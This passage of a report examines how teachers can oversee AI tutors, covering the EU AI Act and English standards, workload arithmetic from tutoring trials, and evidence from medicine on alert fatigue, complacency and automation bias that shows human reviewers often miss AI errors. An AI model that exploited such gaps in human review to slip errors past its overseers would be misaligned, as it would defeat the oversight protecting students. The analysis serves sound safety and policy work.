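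The first power is editing, which lets the teacher fix a single message. The supplier has to build the editing control, and the school has to give the teacher enough time to use it. If the teacher monitors live or reviews messages afterwards, the student has already read the message, so the teacher needs a way to send a correction.

The teacher must also be able to stop a session, for instance when a student is distressed or the AI tutor keeps repeating a mistake. The supplier again has to provide the control. The school should tell teachers they can use it without asking permission, and should decide who will talk to the student next.

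Switching the AI tutor off for a whole class or topic affects lesson plans, so a head teacher will probably want to decide who may do it. The students will also need something else to do, such as a worksheet or a session with a human tutor. Without an alternative, a teacher who suspects a fault has a strong reason to leave the AI tutor running.

The last power teachers need is to get the system changed, which is the only remedy for a misleading hint that keeps coming back. Usually only the supplier can do this, so the school needs a contract that names a contact and sets a deadline for a response. England's standards call for a formal complaints mechanism for safety issues, but a supplier might not count a poor explanation of negative numbers as one, so the contract should also cover teaching faults.

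The effort each power takes will affect how often teachers use it. Under the English standards, products should enforce time limits, and a teacher who overrides a limit has to record a reason, so the extra work falls on the teacher who wants the student to continue. A school could apply the same principle to stopping sessions by letting teachers stop one without giving a reason but requiring a short reason to restart it.

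### What the rules require in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed oversight duties for systems it classes as "high-risk". The main rule, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely.

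Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. The supplier must enable overseers to stay aware that they may come to trust the output too readily. This is a modest requirement, because a person can know about the tendency and still give in to it. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

According to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a school, to appoint overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. A teacher who can't stop a session or get a fault fixed arguably lacks that authority.

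These duties apply only if the system is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses in education, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, covers admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluating outcomes includes cases where the results "steer the learning process". Read literally, this wording could cover almost any AI tutor, since a tutor evaluates an answer before choosing the next hint.

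The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the list more narrowly. They distinguish formative evaluation, which helps a student improve while still learning, from summative evaluation, which contributes to a grade or qualification. Only summative evaluation makes a system high-risk under the heading of learning outcomes.

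| What the AI tutor does | Class under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Gives personalised feedback and guidance during exercises | Not high-risk |
| Adjusts the difficulty of exercises to the student's performance | Not high-risk |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that teachers use when deciding grades | High-risk |
| Determines whether a student moves to a higher-level course | High-risk |

A plain AI tutor is therefore not high-risk, but it can become high-risk if the supplier adds a progress report intended to inform grades. According to the compliance firm Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, so the details may still change.

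Under the draft, a supplier cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to check it, because the class depends on the system's intended purpose. Keeping a teacher in the loop therefore doesn't determine whether an AI grading tool is high-risk. The European Commission treats human oversight as something a high-risk system needs in order to comply.

The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment moved their start date for uses such as education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 14 does not apply even to an AI tutor that feeds into grades, and it still won't apply to a plain tutor after that. The Commission's updated guidelines for educators discuss human oversight in schools, but Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* describes them as non-binding.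 A school that wants real oversight of a plain AI tutor will have to put the duties into its own policies and contracts.

England's standards are mainly for developers and suppliers, and they cover ordinary AI tutors whether or not these affect grades. Under the standards, products should log prompts and responses, alert staff to possible safeguarding issues, and report how long each student uses the product and how often students ask it to do the work for them. These records help a supervising teacher, especially by showing patterns that no single conversation shows. But usage figures will not reveal a wrong hint, so a school that meets the standards still has to decide who reads the logged conversations.

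Neither set of rules governs schools in the United States, where requirements can also differ between states and districts.

### Objections to relying on a human overseer

Some researchers think requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. The policies assume people can do this effectively, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they cannot. If that is right, the requirement fails to catch errors and also gives officials and the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed system, and it lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm onto frontline staff.

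Green's alternative is "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the case. Before buying an AI tutor, a school following this approach would ask for evidence that teachers catch the tutor's errors, instead of assigning a teacher and assuming that they will.

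In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) looks at who takes the blame after something goes wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for technology they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car, and video showed her glancing down before the crash. The local police chief soon said Uber would likely not be at fault. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own safety features, which might have stopped the car, did not work while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver may well have been inattentive, but other people had decided how much the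 car's safety depended on her attention.

An approval log could put a teacher in a similar position. It would show that the teacher approved a harmful message, but probably not that five other students were waiting at the time. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from an association of privacy professionals, notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the supplier's instructions. Schools should therefore check that teachers can follow those instructions. A teacher told to read every message carefully while handling six chats will probably break that instruction on any busy afternoon.

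Operators do not always get the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and that the technicians could not have seen it. Most tutoring errors are too small to attract publicity, so a teacher seems most likely to become a crumple zone after a missed safeguarding disclosure, because the harm could be serious and a teacher's name would be in the log. Elish shows how blame can shift, but we can't estimate how often it does from a handful of accidents.

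Defenders of oversight requirements can reply that the AI Act does not treat the human as a substitute for a safe system. Article 14 is one of several requirements, aimed particularly at risks that remain after the others have been applied. IAPP likewise says that oversight is "not meant to be a catchall". This answers Green well where the other requirements apply. It is a weaker answer for a plain AI tutor, which falls outside the high-risk rules. If a parent asks how the school keeps such a tutor safe, the school may have little to point to besides the teacher.

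Another reply is that a well-written requirement gives overseers the means to do their job. Elish describes how operators during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could not read a crucial water level directly and were misled when they inferred it from another tank. Article 14 requires suppliers to provide the information and controls that such operators lacked. Without the requirement, people would still blame the nearest employee, and that employee would lose their best argument for a working stop button.

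Defenders can also say that imperfect checking is better than none. The LearnLM tutors corrected real mistakes, and a teacher who catches 40% of the errors spares students those errors. Whether students are better off depends on what the school would have done without the teacher. If it would have used the same AI tutor unsupervised, the teacher clearly helps. If it would have chosen a more reliable tutor or kept the AI away from students, then the other 60% of the errors reach students partly because the school trusted the supervision, which is Green's concern.

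Oversight also gives students and parents a person who can answer for what happened, but it is fair to hold that person responsible only for what they could control. The written standard can specify who is responsible for each kind of error: the teacher for a wrong sum in a message they had time to read, the school for the number of chats it assigned, and the supplier for a fault that teachers have already reported.

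## Working out how many conversations one teacher can check

A school that is responsible for how many chats it assigns to each teacher needs some basis for choosing that number. The closest thing to a measurement is a small test in an appendix to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, which the LearnLM team ran after its main trial. Six tutors did their usual job while six others played students. The players opened a new chat every minute until the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or a player saw more than a minute of inactivity. The researchers then counted the open chats. They ran the test with tutors writing every message themselves, and again with tutors supervising LearnLM's drafts.

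| | Tutor writing alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Chats open when the tutor reached the limit | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Average length of a chat | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Estimated chats per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Estimated cost per chat | £0.997 | £0.861 |

The hourly figure is the number of open chats multiplied by 60 and divided by the length of a chat in minutes. The cost is based on a tutor earning £35.29 an hour, the average UK rate for online tutoring, and the model costing less than half a penny per chat.

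Tutors could keep about 50% more chats open with LearnLM, but they completed only 16% more per hour because supervised chats lasted longer. Each chat took 102 seconds of the tutor's time without LearnLM and 87 seconds with it. Tutors had to revise each draft until they were fully happy with it, and doing that properly seems to take nearly as long as writing the messages.

### How long the tutor had for each draft

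The LearnLM team puts a typical supervised session at about eight conversation turns. If all eight were drafts for the tutor to check, then at 41.2 chats an hour the tutor would check about 330 drafts an hour, or one about every 11 seconds.

However, "turns" may include the student's messages, in which case there were fewer drafts. The trial's 3,617 drafts came from at least 467 supervised sessions, so the average was at most 7.7 per session. The team estimated computing costs at half a US cent per session, which would pay for about five drafts of the stated length. With five drafts per session, the tutor would have had about 17 seconds for each.

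In those 11 to 17 seconds, the tutor had to read the student's reply, remember where the conversation had got to, read the draft, decide whether to send it and sometimes edit it. The median edit in the main trial was 59 characters, which takes most people 15 to 20 seconds to type. If tutors in the test changed a quarter of the drafts, as in the trial, and spent 20 seconds in total on each of those, they had between 8 and 17 seconds for each draft they approved. That is probably enough to notice a wrong highest common factor, but barely enough to work out whether a hint addresses this particular student's misconception.

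These figures also describe tutors at their limit, because the researchers counted chats at the moment a tutor could no longer keep up. A school that plans for 3.5 chats per teacher can expect its teachers to fall behind. With a third fewer chats, a teacher would handle about 27 an hour and have 16 to 26 seconds per draft.

The team calls the test informal, and its result is probably too favorable because the test was short and the "students" were tutors, who are unlikely to have refused to cooperate or typed nonsense. The source of the 5.1-minute figure is also unclear. It appears alongside the test results, but a note to the cost table attributes it to the main trial, where tutors probably had fewer chats open. If supervised chats took six minutes under a heavier load, a tutor would get through 35 an hour, about the same as a tutor working alone.

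### A class of 30

In the LearnLM sessions, each student received a message every 40 to 60 seconds. A teacher who has to approve every message can keep up that pace for only a few students. The table shows what happens as more students chat at once, first if the teacher always spends 15 seconds on each draft, and then if the school requires that every student get a message each minute.

| Students chatting at once | Wait between messages, at 15 seconds per draft | Checking time per draft, at one message a minute |
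|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 6 | 1.5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 2.5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 30 | 7.5 minutes | 2 seconds |

If one teacher had to approve every message while all 30 students were chatting, a conversation with five messages from the AI tutor would take more than half an hour. Approval before sending stops being feasible somewhere between three and six simultaneous chats per teacher. Even at the limit of 3.5 chats each, a class of 30 would need nine teachers.

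The school has to plan for the busy moments rather than the average, although a whole class seldom needs help at once. Suppose each student spends a tenth of the lesson in a chat, and students get stuck independently of one another. On average three will be chatting, which one teacher can manage, but more than three will be chatting for about 35% of the lesson. If each student spends only a twentieth of the lesson in a chat, that falls to about 6%. Real classes will be worse than this, because students tend to get stuck on the same hard question.

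In the LearnLM trial, a team of tutors stayed on call during lessons to deal with this. A tutoring company can do the same across many schools, since classes are often busy at different times. A single classroom teacher can't, and usually also has 30 students in the room to look after.

Live monitoring removes the queue, but messages go unread. Thirty students chatting at the trial's pace would receive 30 to 47 messages a minute. A teacher who did nothing but read, at ten messages a minute, would see between a fifth and a third of them.

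Software could alert the teacher to the messages that most need attention, but handling alerts also takes work. Hospitals have had this problem with wearable sensors that monitor patients continuously. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on these sensors, covers 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alerts, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes staff deliberately turned alarms off.

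### What review afterwards can cover

When teachers review conversations afterwards, the limit is how many they manage to read. In the Saarland study, eight tutors were each required to read five conversations a week. If they all did so for 12 weeks, they would have read 480, or about 19% of the 2,493 "interactions" students produced.

That calculation works only if an interaction is a whole conversation. Faas and colleagues do not define "interaction", but their numbers fit this reading. The 2,493 interactions among 159 students over 12 weeks come to about 1.3 per student per week, which is plausible for conversations about a weekly exercise and far too low for single messages. The true share checked could also be higher than 19%, because five was a minimum and some tutors may have read more, or lower, if two tutors picked the same conversation.

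Each tutor would have needed to review 26 conversations a week to read everything. At five minutes each, that would take a little over two hours, which a university could pay for. But these tutors already found five a week tedious, so they probably wouldn't have given the twentieth the same attention as the first.

Whether 19% is enough depends on what the school wants to find. If tutors choose conversations at random, they have a 19% chance of reading an error that occurs in only one conversation, and they may still miss it. The chance of reading at least one example rises to about 66% for a fault in five conversations and 88% for a fault in ten. Reading a sample is therefore a reasonable way to discover recurring faults, but it does little to protect any particular student.

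Most schools would struggle to match Saarland's 19% coverage. A secondary teacher with five classes of 30, whose students used an AI tutor as often as the Saarland students did, would be responsible for about 195 conversations a week. Reading five would cover less than 3% of them. To match Saarland's coverage, the teacher would have to read about 38 a week in addition to their other work.

### What doctors do with too many warnings

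The sums so far are based on a teacher using the full 15 seconds available for each draft. Research on prescribing software gives some reason to doubt that teachers will. The software warns doctors when a drug they order might interact with another or when the patient may be allergic to it, and doctors can follow or override the warning. "Alert fatigue" is the usual name for dismissing warnings because there are too many or because too few matter.

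Although a doctor who overrides a warning goes against the software and a teacher who approves a draft goes along with it, a quick click lets both continue working, and most of the prompts they see turn out to need no action.

In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025), O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%.

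Doctors can be right to ignore four warnings in five. An article from Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the 382, usually rightly. Overriding fewer would have meant wasting time or changing prescriptions that were fine.

To separate sensible overrides from fatigue, someone has to go back through the patients' records and judge each one. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies of overrides. Where reviewers had judged whether the overrides were appropriate, the share that passed ranged from 29% to 100%. An outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, shows how little the override rate reveals:

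| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, per 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode the two kinds of warning at similar rates, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy warnings and nearly always wrong to override the kidney warnings. Override rates alone would not reveal this difference. Similarly, a teacher might approve 90% of drafts on both fractions and probability, but with good reason in only one of those topics.

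Medical researchers have been slow to measure alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that said how to tell whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, but the same logic applies to tutoring. If a school measures how well teachers check conversations in the first month, it can compare the sixth month with that baseline.

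They also suggest a rough way to tell fatigue from misjudgement. A clinician who is tired of alerts should dismiss every kind of alert at a similar rate, including the important ones. If the rates differ a lot between types, the clinician is still choosing, perhaps badly, and needs better information more than fewer alerts. Similarly, a teacher who edits far more drafts on topics where the AI tutor is known to be weak is probably still reading them.

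### Which kind of workload matters

The best direct test of whether busier people check less found something more specific. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, whose software showed them drug warnings and reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

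Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept a reminder, but the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. If a clinician accepts 20% of reminders when each visit brings three, the same pattern would give a rate of 14% at four per visit and about 10% at five. Going from three reminders to five would then reduce the number accepted per visit from 0.6 to 0.5, so patients would receive slightly less of the recommended care.

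About a quarter of the reminders had already appeared for the same patient that year. The acceptance rate was 10% lower when the share of these repeats was five percentage points higher. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode its later appearances 88% of the time.

The study compared clinicians in ordinary practice, so some of the difference may come from their patients. Patients with several illnesses set off more reminders and leave less time for each one. Ancker and colleagues also could not tell which overrides were mistakes. They measured workload as the number of patients or visits in a year and did not record time pressure or interruptions, so the lack of an effect does not show that a teacher can safely handle six chats at once. But it suggests that a school should worry more about how many drafts a teacher has to check at once than about how many they check in a term.

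The finding about repeats suggests an easy improvement. LearnLM's instructions had told it to use "a creative variety" of emojis, which tutors kept deleting. Changing that line would have spared them these trivial corrections. Each correction takes only a second or two, but it gets the teacher used to treating a draft as something to tidy.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people simply get used to an alert. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each and found no general decline in acceptance. Only the flu vaccination reminder for older patients peaked early and then fell, probably because many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by then. Other results are mixed:

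- Embi and Leonard, whose trial Ancker and colleagues cite, found that doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.
- Topaz and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 86.3% of drug-allergy alerts and that the rate rose over time, according to *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*.
- Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of alerts about certain painkillers every year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend, as *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports.

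The painkiller alert is the most encouraging of these but the least like supervising an AI tutor. It appeared only for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs, a total of 2,361 times in five years. A teacher working at the pace of the LearnLM test would review that many drafts in 7 to 12 hours.

Asking teachers whether they feel overloaded can't replace measuring what they catch. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff said useless alerts caused them little fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts. Similarly, a teacher who no longer reads the drafts could truthfully report that the workload is fine.

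Some systems counter inattention by making a warning impossible to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. However, the hospital used the mandatory level for fewer than 3% of its alerts. If a teacher has to approve each of the AI tutor's messages before it is sent, every message becomes a mandatory stop, including the many that are fine, and the teacher can clear each one with a click.

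### Where the saved time goes

The LearnLM estimate of a 13.6% saving per chat assumes that the company fills the tutor's freed time with more chats. If a supervising tutor handled the same 35.4 chats an hour as a tutor working alone, each chat would cost slightly more than before, because the company would also be paying for the model. A company that adopts an AI tutor to save money therefore has to give each supervising tutor more chats an hour.

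The number of chats assigned to each tutor could easily ratchet up. As tutors get used to the system, or as the model improves, they approve drafts faster. The company sees spare capacity and assigns another chat. Tutors must then work at the faster pace they once chose, while the rule still requires them to read every draft and revise it until satisfied.

The table continues the LearnLM calculation beyond what the team tested. The last two rows are hypothetical.

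| Chats per hour | Cost per chat | Tutor's time per chat | Tutor's time per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.4 | £1.00 | 102 seconds | 13–20 seconds |
| 41.2 | £0.86 | 87 seconds | 11–17 seconds |
| 60 | £0.59 | 60 seconds | 8–12 seconds |
| 100 | £0.36 | 36 seconds | 5–7 seconds |

Nobody observed this ratchet in the LearnLM trial, so it remains an inference from the costs and incentives, though some signs point the same way. When the team asked its 17 tutors for LearnLM's most useful feature, 82% chose "supporting multiple students at the same time", so tutors may welcome a larger caseload, at least at first. Faas and colleagues also cite research in which automation was supposed to lighten people's work but instead condensed and intensified it. But a larger caseload isn't inevitable. The lecture team set the Saarland tutors' quota and had no commercial reason to raise it.

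Less checking time can also be reasonable if the AI tutor has improved. Suppose 2% of its drafts contain an error and the teacher catches 75% of those errors, so 0.5% of messages reach students with an error. The company then doubles the teacher's caseload, and the catch rate falls to 50%. If the AI tutor is no better than before, the share of faulty messages doubles to 1%. If a new model has halved the error rate, the share stays at 0.5%, and twice as many students get help for the same money. However, the company probably won't know the error rate or the catch rate, even though it will know the exact new cost per chat.

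A school can guard against this by writing a maximum number of chats per teacher into the rule. To set the limit, it can time a few teachers as they carefully check and edit a batch of real drafts. If a careful check takes 20 seconds, including edits, and students should get a message every minute, the limit is three chats per teacher. A fourth chat would cut the time for each draft to 15 seconds. Two chats is safer if the teacher has anything else to do. The contract with a tutoring company can state the limit and require evidence that the catch rate has held up before the company raises it.

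## Predicting how checking changes when the AI is usually right

A limit on chats gives the teacher time to check each draft, but the teacher may still stop checking closely. Nearly every check of a good AI tutor finds nothing wrong. Each correct message gives the teacher less reason to read the next one closely, so the teacher's attention moves to work that seems to need it more. Because errors are rare, the teacher may also miss one even while reading the message that contains it.

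### When a check is worth its cost

A check takes time whether or not it finds anything. It pays off only when the message is wrong and the teacher notices. A check is therefore worth making if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the probability that the message contains an error, *c* is the chance that the check catches it, *L* is the cost of a missed error and *k* is the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With a check, the school pays *k* and still loses *p*(1 − *c*)*L* on average, because some errors get through anyway. Checking is better when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to the rule above.

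Suppose a careful check takes 15 seconds and catches 75% of errors, and each missed error wastes 20 minutes, counting the student's confusion and the time someone later spends fixing it. The table applies the rule to two imaginary AI tutors.

| | Errs once in 50 messages | Errs once in 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time saved by a check | 18 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Time spent on a check | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
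| Is the check worth making? | Yes, narrowly | No |
| Cost of a miss at which checking starts to pay | 17 minutes | 5.6 hours |

A teacher needs a little over four hours to check 1,000 messages from either tutor. In that time, the teacher catches 15 of the weaker tutor's errors. The better tutor makes only one error, and the teacher has a one-in-four chance of missing it.

Under this rule and with these figures, a teacher can reasonably stop checking the better tutor closely, but would be complacent to stop checking the weaker one. The answer also depends on the kind of error. A slightly stilted tone probably never justifies a 15-second check, but a missed sign that a child is at risk could do far more harm than 5.6 lost hours, so such signs are worth looking for however rare they are.

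Teachers may not weigh the lost time as the school would, because they spend the 15 seconds themselves but the student loses most of the 20 minutes. Some errors also take longer to detect, such as a hint that doesn't fit the student's misconception. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to verify. In tutoring, teachers may therefore be most tempted to approve hints without checking them when those hints most need their judgement.

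### Learning to check less

The rule assumes that the teacher knows how often the AI tutor is wrong. In practice, the teacher has to estimate this from experience, and a short run of good messages can be misleading.

Suppose a teacher's training included 20 sample messages, one of which was wrong. If the next 40 messages all look fine, the teacher has seen one error in 60 messages. In the example above, a careful check stops being worthwhile at that rate. At the pace of the LearnLM workload test, checking those 40 messages would take roughly 7 to 11 minutes.

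This could easily happen with the weaker tutor, even though checking it is worthwhile. If it errs once in 50 messages and the teacher notices 75% of the errors, there is about a 55% chance that the teacher will notice none in 40 messages. A teacher who then reads less closely will notice even fewer errors, which makes the tutor look better than it is and seems to justify reading even less closely. This can happen even if the teacher never does this arithmetic, because unless students complain or somebody else audits the messages, the teacher learns about errors only by checking. As the teacher checks less, there is less evidence that checking is still needed.

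Experiments on automation suggest that people's attention can slip about this quickly. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a desktop flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand, managed the fuel and monitored an automated system that detected malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

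After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. But when monitoring the system was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and changes in its reliability made no difference.

The competing tasks matter for tutoring because a supervising teacher nearly always has some, even if they are only other open chats. A teacher with just one chat open and nothing else to do may check it well for a long time.

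The experiment compared steady automation with changing automation, so it does not show that people monitor automation poorly just because it is reliable. A teacher might also become less watchful with an AI tutor that makes mistakes at a steady, moderate rate, as long as nothing prompts the teacher to reconsider how good it is. If teachers behave like these participants, their checking could first lapse during the first lesson.

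Experience offers teachers limited protection against complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found both complacency and automation bias in novices and experts alike. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. A staff handbook that tells teachers to stay alert is therefore unlikely to help much.

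### Errors too rare to notice

Some people miss errors even when looking for them, because they rarely find any. The best-known evidence comes from breast screening, where radiologists read many mammograms (breast X-rays) in a row and only about three in 1,000 show cancer.

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after this ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, so half the mammograms they read there showed cancer.

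The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. Those 15 cancers were therefore visible to skilled readers who expected to find many cancers.

The laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists there knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting for the result. Evans and colleagues think this difference is unlikely to explain the gap, because it should have made radiologists more careful in the clinic, where they missed more cancers. They accept, though, that they could not test rarity by itself, because raising the share of cancers to 50% in a real clinic would have revealed the experiment.

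Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people seem to become less willing to report a doubtful one and quicker to stop searching when they have found nothing. A teacher affected in the same way would accept an ambiguous hint and stop reading a long message before the end.

Trying harder may not help much. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, which describes the mammography experiment, explains that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this behaviour. A radiologist can know that a cancer is rare and important and still search as if it probably isn't there.

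People can be much worse at finding items that rarely appear. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a phone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found items 92% of the time if those items appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of the time if they appeared in less than 0.15%.

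The two imaginary tutors fall on either side of that gap, with error rates of 2% and 0.1%. If teachers caught errors at the same rates as the players, the weaker tutor would make 2,000 errors in 100,000 messages, and 160 would reach students. The better tutor would make 100 errors, and 73 would reach students. Students would still be safer with the better tutor, but cutting the AI's errors twentyfold would only roughly halve the number they saw. A luggage game is a poor guide to the exact catch rates, and nobody has run the equivalent test with hints. But the calculation shows why a school can't assume that a teacher who caught most of last year's errors will catch the same share after the AI improves.

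The game also suggests that the rarity of each type of error matters, even if a reviewer often finds something else to fix. The tutors reviewing LearnLM's drafts often fixed pacing, clarity or tone, but the factual errors counted came to only 0.14% of the drafts. A tutor might become very good at noticing when a draft asks too many questions and still miss a wrong number.

Sending the teacher only the more doubtful messages would make errors somewhat more common among those the teacher checks, but perhaps not by enough. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe made a similar point about cancer screening. If 0.4% of the women screened have cancer and software removes half the scans from the radiologists' pile, the share with cancer among the rest rises to only 0.8%.

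### What a wrong suggestion does to experts

Seeing the AI's proposed message can also bias a supervising teacher's judgement towards it. Several experiments have measured this effect by giving clinicians advice the researchers knew was wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images and guiding the next step in care. The screen showed them a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

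| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had more than 15 years of experience on average. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* quotes Dratsch as surprised that the false suggestions affected them too. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the drop doesn't measure how much worse they did than they would have done alone. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column, in which case some of the gap would come from losing that help rather than from harm done by false suggestions.

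A smaller experiment used less obvious mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how researchers in Milan moved 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible, without telling the six radiologists who used them. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). A slightly off-target hint is probably more like these mistakes than like a wildly wrong diagnosis.

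*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes that a commercial AI had made, whereas the researchers in both earlier experiments invented the errors. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a device tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the AI, which marked areas it rated as suspicious. The journal *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026.

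The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (ten of the 14) alone and 39% (between five and six) with the AI. Readers did better with the AI in another 14 cases, where it had raised false alarms. The median reader correctly cleared 21% of these cases alone and 39% with the AI.

A reader who copied the AI would have done worse on its false alarms. Both results could arise if readers called back fewer women, with or without cancer, when they had the AI, perhaps because an unmarked image reassured them and a weak mark gave them something specific to examine and reject. The order of the readings might also have affected the results, since everyone read the cases without the AI first.

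Eye tracking showed that readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second when the AI had missed a cancer, compared with 0.47 when reading alone. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) interprets this as reduced search effort that left lesions undetected. However, the difference amounts to about one fixation in a 30-second reading, which seems too small to explain why readers missed so many more cancers. Some readers may have looked at the right spot and decided that it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

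For a school, this result suggests that an error the AI doesn't flag is more dangerous than a false warning. A false warning gives the teacher something to examine, but most AI tutors' drafts show no sign of doubt, and the wrong ones look much like the right ones. Adding more warnings also takes up time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median mammogram reading took 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it made four or more marks.

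### Physicians with faulty chatbot advice

A chatbot's written advice resembles an AI tutor's draft more than a mark on an X-ray does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

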